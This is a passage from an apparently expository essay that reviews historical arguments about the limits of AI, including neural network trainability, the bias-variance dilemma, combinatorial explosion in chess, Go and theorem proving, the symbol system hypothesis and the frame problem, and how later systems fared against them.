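3. Set the n output weights in order. Only the first unit responds to the lowest example, so its weight settles that answer. The second unit's weight then settles the next answer without disturbing the one before, and so on up the list.

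Deciding whether any weights fit the training examples is NP-complete for a network with two hidden units. The problem is trivial when there are as many hidden units as examples, because such weights always exist, though a network built this way has only memorised its examples.

### Local minima

In practice, people train neural networks with gradient descent, the hill-climbing method behind backpropagation. Wilson (2025) writes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the fear of getting stuck in poor local minima was historically among the most common objections to deep learning, the training of networks with many layers.

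Zhang and colleagues were studying a different question, but their experiment was in effect a severe test of the argument that large networks could not be trained. They gave random labels to the training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. This left no pattern to find, so a network could succeed only by memorising 50,000 arbitrary answers. Gradient descent, with its settings unchanged, brought the training error to zero and took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in a thousand categories, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels.

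Whether a neural network can be trained reliably seems to depend on its size. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) trained networks with one hidden layer of varying width. Results for the small networks depended so much on the starting weights that the researchers started each one from the trained weights of the next smaller network. Large networks reached almost zero error from ordinary random starting weights. So the worry about training was reasonable for the small networks of the 1980s but did not hold for large ones.

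Experiments from 2018 that Wilson describes also count against the picture of isolated valleys. If one trains the same large network twice from different random starts, a simple curve through the space of possible weights usually joins the two results, and the training error stays close to zero along it. The networks on the curve make different predictions on new inputs, so they are not copies of one another. These observations about the networks people actually train don't prove that gradient descent will always succeed, and the hardness theorems give good reason to think it won't for small fixed networks.

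### Learning and prior structure

A network that can memorise 50,000 random labels could also memorise its training data, so it is unclear why it would generalise. In the introduction to *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that "significant learning at a significant rate presupposes some significant prior structure". They thought that adjusting the weights given to a set of tests worked well when someone had chosen the tests to suit the task, as in Arthur Samuel's checkers program, but they saw little hope for a nearly universal machine whose tests nobody had matched to a particular problem. They answered the objection that people are universal learners by saying that brains and cultures are highly structured, and that a child still takes years to become a universal learner.

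Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, turned this intuition into a quantitative argument. Suppose a network must predict a number y from an input x. Let g be the average value of y for that input, which is the best possible prediction. Let f be the prediction of a network trained on one particular training set, and let m be the average of f over all the training sets of the same size that one might have drawn. Then

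y − f = (y − g) + (g − m) + (m − f)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products all average to zero, because g − m is a fixed number, y − g averages to zero over new cases, m − f averages to zero over training sets, and the new case is independent of the training set. This leaves

average of (y − f)² = average of (y − g)² + (g − m)² + average of (m − f)²

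The three terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Noise is the unpredictability of y itself. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the predictions over training sets, and variance measures how much the prediction depends on the training set. For example, suppose y is 9 or 11 equally often, and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 11, 12 and 13. The noise is 1, the squared bias is (10 − 12)² = 4, and the variance is 2/3. They add up to 5⅔, which is also the average of the six possible squared errors.

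Geman and colleagues argued that a small network has high bias, because it can represent few functions, while a large one has high variance, because it can fit the noise in its training set. In their words, "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". As the network grows, the total error should therefore fall and then rise in a U shape. Faster hardware would not help, because only more data can reduce both bias and variance, and they thought hard problems would need more data than could be obtained.

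They tested this on two tasks. In the first, networks learned from 100 points whether a location in a rectangle lay above or below a wavy line. They repeated the training with 100 different samples to measure bias and variance directly. The largest network, with 15 hidden units, did best when the labels were exact, but a network with one hidden unit did best when the labels near the line were partly random.

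The second task used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, each a 16-by-16 grid of black and white pixels. Geman and colleagues flipped each pixel with a probability of 20% to make the task harder. They trained networks on 200 digits at a time and tested them on 600 others. The best networks got roughly 40% of the digits wrong. As the researchers added hidden units, bias fell and variance rose at first, but variance dipped in the largest networks. They attributed the dip to convergence problems and to stopping training early, and kept their view of the basic trend.

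"Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma" (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) concluded that the feedforward networks of the time were "largely inadequate" for difficult problems in perception and learning. It asked whether one could hope to make both bias and variance small, on interesting problems, with training sets of reasonable size, and answered "no rather than yes".

This verdict applied only to networks that start with almost nothing built in and learn from raw data. One could escape the dilemma by building in a bias that does no harm on the problem at hand. They demonstrated this on clean digits with a method that labels a new digit by finding the most similar stored ones. When they measured similarity by how far one digit must be bent to match another, instead of by counting the pixels that differ, the method improved markedly and beat their neural networks. But they believed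 that someone had to design such biases for each problem, and that finding the right ones was harder and more fundamental than learning itself. In their summary they wrote that learning to recognise objects in real scenes from examples was, for all practical purposes, not feasible.

### Fitting the data exactly

Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on both true and random labels. Without any of the usual measures against memorising, such as penalties on large weights, every network fitted all the true labels of its training images and at least 99.8% of the random ones.

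| Network | Weights | Accuracy on new images after training on true labels | After training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (reduced version) | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (reduced version) | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 10.48% |

Random guessing among ten categories is right 10% of the time. The networks had about thirty times as many weights as training images and were flexible enough to memorise pure noise, yet the best of them classified about 86% of real photographs correctly. The last two columns differ only in the labels, so a network's flexibility alone cannot explain why it generalises or show that it won't.

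The classical theory of learning consists largely of arguments of this kind. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives a clear account of it. The theory's main theorems guarantee that if a learner chooses from a simple enough class of functions, its error on new cases will probably be close to its error in training. For a class of H functions and n examples, one such theorem states that the gap is at most √((ln H + ln 40)/2n) with 95% probability. The Inception network in the table, with 32 bits for each weight, has about 2 to the power of 53 million possible settings. With 50,000 examples, the formula guarantees only that the error rate is at most 1,900%. This bound is true but uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 100%, and it is not evidence that the actual error is high.

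Belkin and colleagues measured how error changes as models grow. They used 10,000 handwritten digits to train a simple relative of neural networks in which the hidden units are fixed at random and only the output weights are learned. At first the error on new digits followed the expected U-shaped curve. It peaked when the number of hidden units reached 10,000, the number of examples. At that size the model could only just fit the data and was useless as a classifier. With more hidden units, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They named this pattern double descent. Ordinary networks with one trained hidden layer behaved similarly. With 4,000 digits and ten categories, their error peaked at about 40,000 weights, or some 50 hidden units.

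Their explanation is that a model at the peak has essentially one way to fit every example, even if its output must swing wildly between them. A larger model has many ways, and the training method tends to pick one with small weights, which gives a smoother function. When they used 40 random units to fit ten points on a graph, the overall size of the weights was about 695 on their scale. With 4,000 units, it was about 159, and the curve was visibly smoother.

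Double descent does not explain all modern systems. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly may take about a billion weights, more than many networks for that task have, and they think the classical U-shaped curve describes these smaller networks better. Wilson notes that many language models also have too few weights to fit their training data exactly. The experiments do show that a model can fit its training data perfectly and still generalise well, although a standard textbook warned that such a model would typically generalise poorly.

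### An identity and an assumption

The formula of Geman and colleagues still holds, because it is an identity that applies to any learner, any amount of data and any size of network. But it only expresses the error as a sum of terms that include bias and variance. A lower bias would force a higher variance if the total error were fixed, but it is not. The U-shaped curve depends on the further assumption that variance keeps rising as networks grow.

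Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, tested the assumed trade-off by measuring bias and variance on several image datasets, and found that both can fall as a network gets wider. Neal also re-examined the graphs that Geman and colleagues published in 1992. In the digit experiment, variance falls over roughly the last two-thirds of the range of network sizes. In the wavy-line task with exact labels, it falls between about 7 and 15 hidden units. The evidence for a trade-off in neural networks had never been strong, though it was clear for the other methods Geman and colleagues tried.

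The dip that they attributed to convergence problems could be an early observation of the second descent. In the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, the peak before that descent came when the number of weights equalled the number of examples times the number of categories. If the same rule applies here, 200 digits in ten categories put the peak at about 2,000 weights. The digit networks reached that number at seven or eight hidden units, and the largest had 24. This explanation of the dip is only a guess, since stopping the training early tends to hide the peak. But the phenomenon was already in print, and Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989.

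### Where the structure is

The results fit Minsky and Papert's remark about prior structure surprisingly well. The three networks in the table have similar numbers of weights and all fit the training images perfectly, yet their accuracy on new images ranges from 52% to 86%. The two more accurate networks are convolutional, which means they apply the same small detectors at every position in the image. Their designers built in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Geman and colleagues recommended this sort of harmless bias and cited early convolutional networks with approval.

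But structure can also be a preference among solutions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, rather than a restriction on them. Wilson's main example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that increases with the power of x, so that the fitted curve uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In Wilson's tests, a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, on small and large data sets and on simple and complicated curves. The penalised polynomial can represent everything that the unpenalised one can, and the penalty is enough to prevent overfitting.

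Large networks similarly seem to tend towards solutions that can be described briefly. The reason is less clear. Many researchers credit gradient descent, which in simple models provably finds the solution with the smallest weights. Wilson disagrees, citing experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fitted the data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. On this view, solutions that generalise well take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that don't, and increasingly so as networks grow. Wilson regards the reason as an open question.

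Wilson also offers a theorem. If we give each function h a share P(h) before seeing the data, with the shares summing to 1, then with high probability the gap between training error and true error is at most about √(ln(1/P(h))/(2n)), where n is the number of training examples. The bound depends on the share of the function that training selects, not on how many functions were available. If functions with short descriptions get large shares, a network that fits 50,000 images perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits has a guaranteed error rate below 27%, however many weights it started with. For one real network with millions of weights, a bound of this kind guarantees an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

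Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations of this type appeal to a kind of simplicity that no theorem connects to generalisation. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of functions, whereas the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. Wilson's bound is a proof, but it only partly answers the objection, because it holds for any shares fixed in advance. Someone who gave the largest shares to long and complicated functions would get equally good guarantees for those, so the theorem does not favour simplicity. Simple functions do better only because they happen to fit real photographs and text.

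The data therefore have to supply some of the structure. Averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs, no learner does better than any other on cases it has not seen (the no-free-lunch theorem), and a network trained on random labels cannot generalise because the data contain no pattern to learn. In this sense Minsky and Papert were right, and no later technology could have proved them wrong. The belief that the structure had to suit one particular task, and that a person had to work it out, reflected the technology of the time. Image recognition moved from hand-designed features to convolutional networks, and then increasingly to the transformer, a general design that also underlies large language models and has fewer built-in assumptions about images. Wilson reports that after training, transformers can respond even more consistently than convolutional networks when an object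 shifts position, although nobody built that property into them.

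## Arguments from the number of possibilities: chess, Go and theorem proving

Most symbolic AI programs solved problems by search. They listed the possible steps, then the possible steps after each of those, and looked for a sequence that reached the goal. The standard objection was combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. With ten choices at each step, two steps allow a hundred sequences and twenty steps allow 10²⁰.

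Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the number of possibilities in chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A player usually has about 30 legal moves, he explained, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, which makes 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, possible games. A machine that examined them all could work backwards from the final positions and play perfectly. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, it would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. This understated the time, since 10¹²⁰ microseconds is about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years.

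Faster hardware barely helps. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, estimates that computers have become about 10⁸ times faster since 1950, which lets them look less than three moves further ahead. Analyzing each position only once helps more, because many games pass through the same positions, but Shannon estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions, which is still too many.

Shannon thought perfect chess was out of reach for a machine and merely legal chess was trivial, so he aimed for something in between. His program would look a few moves ahead and score the positions it reached, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn, and small adjustments for features such as weak pawns. It would then choose the move with the best score, assuming that the opponent always made the most damaging reply. A "type A" program examines every line to a fixed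 depth. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant examining about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes per move. A "type B" program follows only the promising lines and follows them further. Shannon preferred type B because good players seem to work that way. In one experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master thinking aloud considered only 44 positions.

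### A shortcut in nim

A huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a game hard. In nim, two players take turns to remove matches from piles. A player may take any number from a single pile, and whoever takes the last match wins. To see who is winning, write the piles in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win. Here are piles of 3, 4 and 5:

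| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The twos column is odd, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the first pile. That leaves 1, 4 and 5, with every column even. The opponent must then take from one pile, which changes at least one of that pile's digits and makes some column odd.

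The first player can always make every column even again by finding the leftmost odd column, picking a pile with a one in that column, and flipping that pile's digits in every odd column. The leftmost change turns a one into a zero, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal. For example, if the opponent takes the whole pile of 5, the first player cuts the 4 down to 1. An empty table also has every column even, so the first player eventually takes the last match.

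In nim, ten piles of a thousand matches have about 10³⁰ possible positions, but the winning rule needs only ten short binary numbers. Nimrod, a computer that played nim at the 1951 Festival of Britain, used this rule and did no searching.

### Dreyfus's argument about chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent the summer of 1964 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The report that followed, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), lists chess and Go as "uncomputable games". Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, reconstruct the reasoning behind that label as a process of elimination:

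1. If chess is computable in practice, a program must trace the whole tree of possibilities, use a shortcut like the one for nim, or prune the tree with rules of thumb.
2. The whole tree is too large.
3. Chess has no such shortcut.
4. Rules of thumb cannot capture how experts pick out the moves worth examining.
5. So chess is not computable in practice.

Lines 2 and 3 rule out only perfect play, which no human achieves either. Whether a machine could play well depends on line 4. Martin and Williams trace line 4 to Dreyfus's view that rules of thumb have exceptions, and that part of expertise is knowing when to break them. Dreyfus also had a more technical reason, which was that a program must detect when a piece is in danger to prune well. That depends on what defends the piece, whether a capture would expose a king, who is ahead, and much else, and some of these factors depend in turn on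 which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus concluded that the definitions would either stay crude or become circular, and that at this point the limits of such programs would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice".

But a program can judge danger without a complete definition of it, by playing out the next few captures and scoring the result. The score only has to be good enough to rank the moves. Papert, the co-author of *Perceptrons*, made a more general complaint in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He accused Dreyfus of treating a failure to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could.

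According to legend, Dreyfus said that computers would never play good chess, or never beat a ten-year-old, and then lost to a computer himself. He did lose to a program at MIT in 1967. But Martin and Williams traced the claim about the ten-year-old to a sentence in his 1965 report, which describes a 1960 game in which a novice of that age beat a program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. The report also states that a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, and chess is such a problem.

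After a computer beat the world champion in 1997, Dreyfus said on television that he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess. This is consistent with the wording of his report, but the report's tone was more pessimistic than his remark suggests. Dreyfus had also written that significant progress on games like chess would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", modelled on the brain.

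### The Lighthill report

The argument from numbers had its greatest practical effect in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. It published his survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion".

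Lighthill argued that as a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively and cancels any gain in computing power. The programs that worked did so because people had given them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. The best chess programs had reached the standard of an English county club player, and Lighthill gave most of the credit to the people who had devised their scoring formulas. He added that nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to chess. His report caused British academics and funders to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

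Lighthill made a forecast and declined to speculate beyond the end of the twentieth century. He reported a general view that no general-purpose system able to learn and handle a large body of knowledge would appear by then, and none did. The combinatorial explosion does not depend on the date, because the number of combinations is the same in any century. But it sets a permanent limit on machines only if people must supply all useful guidance by hand.

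Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, answered in the same volume that AI researchers had known about the explosion for years and had developed heuristics, or rules of thumb, to contain it. Nobody could yet know how well these would work, and he called Lighthill's doubts about them almost "an act of faith". But he conceded that nobody was in sight of a way to make a program create its own heuristics. Roger Needham, a computer scientist who mostly agreed with Lighthill, cited one general result about heuristics, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael. It concerns programs that search for the shortest route by always extending the path with the lowest total of distance so far plus estimated distance to go. Such a search is certain to find the shortest route if the estimates are never too high.

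John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, also objected that the combinatorial explosion was already well known. But in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* he agreed with the critics that better searching alone would not produce master-level chess. He thought a program would have to recognise the patterns that players call chess ideas. He had bet £250 that programs would do much better by 1978, and he lost.

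### How chess programs improved

Shannon, Dreyfus and McCarthy all underestimated plain search. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's article *Claude Shannon*, type B programs were the most popular until the 1970s, when more processing power and more efficient search allowed type A programs to overtake them.

An important source of that efficiency was alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the decision. In an example of Shannon's, the machine has three possible moves, and the opponent's best replies leave it with scores of +1, −7 and −6. Once the machine has scored the first move and found the −7 reply to the second, it can drop the second move, because the remaining replies cannot raise that move's score. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, a search three moves deep for each side examines about 54,000 final positions instead of 729 million and gives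 the same answer. The growth is still exponential, but the program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which examined some 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It also used a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, a source of guidance missing from Dreyfus's list. When a position had occurred in those games, Martin and Williams explain, the program looked up which moves players had chosen, how often, how strong the players were and how the games ended. It gave the successful moves a bonus, and sometimes played one without any search. Through these moves, the program could draw on what the grandmasters knew but could not put into rules.

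Martin and Williams write that neither Shannon nor Dreyfus anticipated this technique, which is true of the full method, but both knew of parts of it. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings. He also suggested a program that would adjust its scoring formula based on the results of its games, though he thought the known ways of doing this were impractical. Dreyfus described Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which included a learning procedure and had beaten a former Connecticut champion. He attributed its success to the smaller number of possibilities in checkers.

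Martin and Williams probably also overstate the importance of the stored games when they compare them to an early large language model. Chess games soon reach positions that nobody has recorded, where a lookup no longer helps. From then on, Deep Blue relied on search and a scoring formula that its designers had largely worked out by hand.

### Go and self-play

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. With about 250 legal moves at each turn and games of about 150 turns, there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games. The lack of a good formula for scoring positions was a bigger obstacle. All stones are alike, and the value of each depends on the whole board, so counting them helps little. A few months after Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat people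 at Go. His forecast fitted the evidence of the time, since a beginner could overtake the best programs within months.

Nineteen years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. The program, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, used neural networks to guide its search. One network learned to predict the next move from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, and then improved by playing against versions of itself. Another learned from games of self-play to estimate who would win from a given position.

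One network estimates the winner, so the program can stop searching long before the end of the game. If it stops after six turns, the 10³⁶⁰ possibilities fall to 250⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁴. If the other network then narrows each turn to five plausible moves, 5⁶ = 15,625 remain. AlphaGo searched more deeply along lines that kept turning out well, rather than using fixed cut-offs like these. Even so, in an earlier match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

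Unlike Deep Blue's lookup, the networks give an answer for positions that have never occurred. This resembles Dreyfus's account of strong human players, who use "global intuition" to find a promising area and then count out the details. That account has held up better than his view that digital computers could not do the intuitive part.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games and started with random play. At each turn, its search found better moves than its neural network alone would have suggested, and training then adjusted the network to predict those moves and the winner of the game. The improved network made later searches stronger. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. People still supplied the rules and the learning method, but the program had created its own heuristics, which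 Sutherland had thought nobody knew how to make a program do.

None of this made exhaustive search possible. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that any method that correctly judges every position in chess, generalised to boards of any size, needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the board. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for Go in 1983. Programs like AlphaGo avoid the difficulty by giving up the guarantee of being right, so they can make serious mistakes. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, mostly by creating large encircled groups of stones that KataGo misjudged, and human players could learn the same method.

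### Theorem proving

Theorem proving was one of Lighthill's main examples of combinatorial explosion. Logicians had shown that if a statement follows from a set of axioms in a standard system of logic, a mechanical search through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof. This raised hopes in the 1950s, but they soon faded because the number of possible proofs grows so rapidly with length. With 20 options at each step, there are about 10¹³ candidate proofs of ten steps. Lighthill expected progress to come from closer study of how mathematicians prove theorems.

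Mathematicians often divide a proof into lemmas, smaller results that they prove separately. With 20 options at each step, a 100-step proof is one of about 10¹³⁰ candidates. Ten lemmas of ten steps each require a search through only about 10¹⁴ candidates in total, because the numbers for separate lemmas add instead of multiplying, but finding the right lemmas is hard.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which rewrote the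 proof in 24 days as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

The speed surprised even people doing similar work. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (Han, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article from early September, describes a team led from Tsinghua University whose AI system had checked four key theorems of the classification in seven months. Fifteen people had earlier spent six years on one of the four. The system divided large goals into lemmas and recorded failed attempts to avoid repeating them. A member of the team said that the full classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced it less than eight weeks later.

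Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents' proof follows the original human proof, which supplied most of the lemmas. But the agents had to fill in every step that the mathematicians had left to the reader, and the published record was not always right. Axiom counted 34 noteworthy places where the agents' proof had to depart from it, the most serious of which required proving one theorem a different way. AI systems have also found proofs that nobody had written down, including the 9/4 proof for matrix multiplication and, in November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

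Guided search is safer in theorem proving than in Go because Lean checks the finished proof, however the agents found it. Bad guidance can therefore waste time but cannot get a false proof accepted. The search can still miss a proof that exists, and better guidance cannot remove that risk entirely. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from given axioms. As a consequence, some fairly short theorems have only proofs that are too long for any machine to write out.

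## The assumption that intelligence needs written rules and symbols

Most of the chess programs and theorem provers of the 1960s and 1970s worked by manipulating symbols, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, concluded that every intelligent system must do the same. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

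Symbols in their sense are physical patterns, such as entries in a computer's memory, that combine into larger expressions. A physical symbol system stores expressions and can create, copy, change and delete them. An expression can stand for an object, so the system can use the expression to act on the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. An expression can also stand for a process the system can carry out. For example, a household robot might store the expression IN(CUP, CUPBOARD), along with a rule for replacing that expression when the robot takes the cup out.

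Newell and Simon used "sufficient" to mean that people could organise any large enough symbol system to act with the same scope of intelligence as a person, and "necessary" to mean that any generally intelligent system will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. The second claim implies that no other kind of machine could be generally intelligent, however well built. So although Newell and Simon were optimists about AI, half of their hypothesis is an in-principle argument about the limits of machines.

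Newell and Simon described the physical symbol system hypothesis as an empirical generalisation, not a theorem. Their evidence that symbols were sufficient for intelligence was the growing list of tasks that symbolic programs could handle. Their evidence that symbols were necessary came mainly from psychology, where symbolic programs imitated the steps people reported while solving problems aloud. They also cited the absence of specific competing hypotheses, since they found behaviourism and Gestalt psychology too vague to show how anything could produce intelligent behaviour. They did not discuss neural networks there. A lack of rivals shows only what people have thought of so far, and neural networks trained with backpropagation became a serious rival ten years later.

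It is also unclear how much the hypothesis rules out. Newell and Simon wrote that their symbol systems closely resemble all general-purpose computers. If every 0 and 1 in a computer's memory counts as a symbol, then a neural network running on that computer is a symbol system too. The encyclopedia article *Physical symbol system* explains that, on this reading, the hypothesis means only that intelligence can be digitised. But Newell and Simon said they were making a more specific claim, about the architecture of intelligent systems. In practice, researchers in symbolic AI also assumed that people would write the symbols and rules themselves, which is not part of the hypothesis.

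### The box in the pen

This further assumption is easiest to see in an argument about translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, had worked on machine translation since the early 1950s and had come to think that its main goal was a mistake. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, asked how a machine could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy who has been looking for his toy box. The argument runs as follows:

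1. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and other languages normally use different words for the two.
2. Neither the grammar nor the rest of the story settles which is meant.
3. A reader knows at once that it is the playpen, because a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.
4. A machine would therefore have to know the usual sizes of pens and boxes. Other sentences depend on other facts, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
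5. The facts that people know are in a sense infinite in number. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.
6. So it was out of the question to give a machine this knowledge, and without it no machine could match a qualified human translator.

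Bar-Hillel wavered between a forecast and a claim about all machines. He wrote that high-quality automatic translation would not arrive in the foreseeable future, but also that "no existing or imaginable program" could work out the meaning of "pen" in this story. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) stated more firmly that even for scientific texts, the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified people. Other specialists found this persuasive, including Oettinger (1963), who called the critique too well known to repeat and agreed with its main outlines.

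Bar-Hillel was right that a translator needs knowledge that is not on the page. He was answering Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research on machine translation. Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine the meaning of any word from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring that knowledge with them. A program that took a nearby "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means a writing tool would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

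The infinite number of facts was less of an obstacle than it seems. A few rules of arithmetic yield all the facts about the chairs, and Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might be able to make such inferences. The encyclopedia seemed absurd because of the work needed to supply it. The scope premise is that a machine can know only what people have written down for it in a form its program can use, which was true of every translation program in 1960. Bar-Hillel was aware of the alternative of learning from text, since one section of his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, criticises the "overestimation of statistics". But nobody then had a statistical method that could learn the size of a playpen from ordinary writing. A language model can, because people mention playpens, toy boxes and what fits into them in many other texts. So Weaver's method works if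 the machine can also draw on what it has learned from millions of other pages.

### The frame problem

Even a small number of written facts caused trouble once something in the world changed. In 1969, the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove in logic that someone who looks up another person's telephone number and dials it will reach that person. The proof failed until they added the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

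The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a simpler example. Suppose a program has two rules: painting an object gives it a new colour, and moving an object gives it a new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because the rules allow for moving an object to change its colour. The programmer therefore has to add a statement that moving an object doesn't change its colour, and another that painting it doesn't change its position.

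With 100 actions and 200 properties, there are 20,000 action-property pairs. If each action changes two properties, the programmer needs 200 statements about what changes and 19,800 about what does not. The frame problem, in its original, logical form, is the problem of finding a shorter way to express all these non-effects.

An obvious remedy is a general rule that everything stays the same unless there is reason to think otherwise, but ordinary logic cannot express this rule because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. The program must be able to withdraw its conclusion about the object's colour if it is told that someone moved the object into a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, but the first versions failed in simple cases. In one well-known example, someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires at a victim. A program that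 assumed as few changes as possible could not rule out that the gun had become unloaded during the wait, because the victim would then survive and the total number of changes would be no greater.

Later methods avoided such results. One of them, developed by Raymond Reiter, uses a single statement for each property. For example, an object is blue after an action if the action was painting it blue, or if it was blue before and the action was not painting it another colour. With 200 properties, 200 such statements cover everything, and the 19,800 statements about non-effects are no longer needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the logical problem as more or less solved, and the solutions came from within symbolic AI.

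The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor had meanwhile given the name "frame problem" to a wider problem. Suppose a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea. It must update its record of where the cup is, and of any spoon in the cup, but the teapot, the date and the temperature have not changed. A robot with as much knowledge as a person cannot check every fact each time it moves an arm, so it must consider only the relevant ones. Fodor called this difficulty "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Relevance also depends on what the robot is doing. If it is cleaning the cupboard, what matters is that the shelf under the cup is now bare. Rules about what is relevant in each context would need further rules for recognising the context, and Dreyfus, who attacked the reliance on rules more generally, thought that this would go on without end.

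A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but it cannot work out that those were the right things to look up. The main difficulty is therefore deciding what is relevant, not the amount of information stored. Defenders of symbolic AI have replied that humans also miss relevant facts, and that a program needs only good rules of thumb. Fodor answered that this does not explain where the rules of thumb come from.

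The wider problem seems hard mainly when knowledge is pictured as a long list of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the problem in these terms, although it notes that some philosophers think it also arises for neural networks. A large language model stores what it learned in training across its weights, not in a list it has to search, and using those weights takes the same amount of computation for each new piece of text however many facts they encode. The model also uses weights set in training to compute how strongly each earlier piece of text should influence the next one, so nobody has to write rules of relevance.

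This answers Fodor's question about where the rules of thumb could come from, but it does not guarantee that they are right. A model can still overlook a relevant fact or give too much weight to an irrelevant one. This is also not a theory of relevance, because the model's developers cannot state the rules it follows.

### Writing common sense by hand

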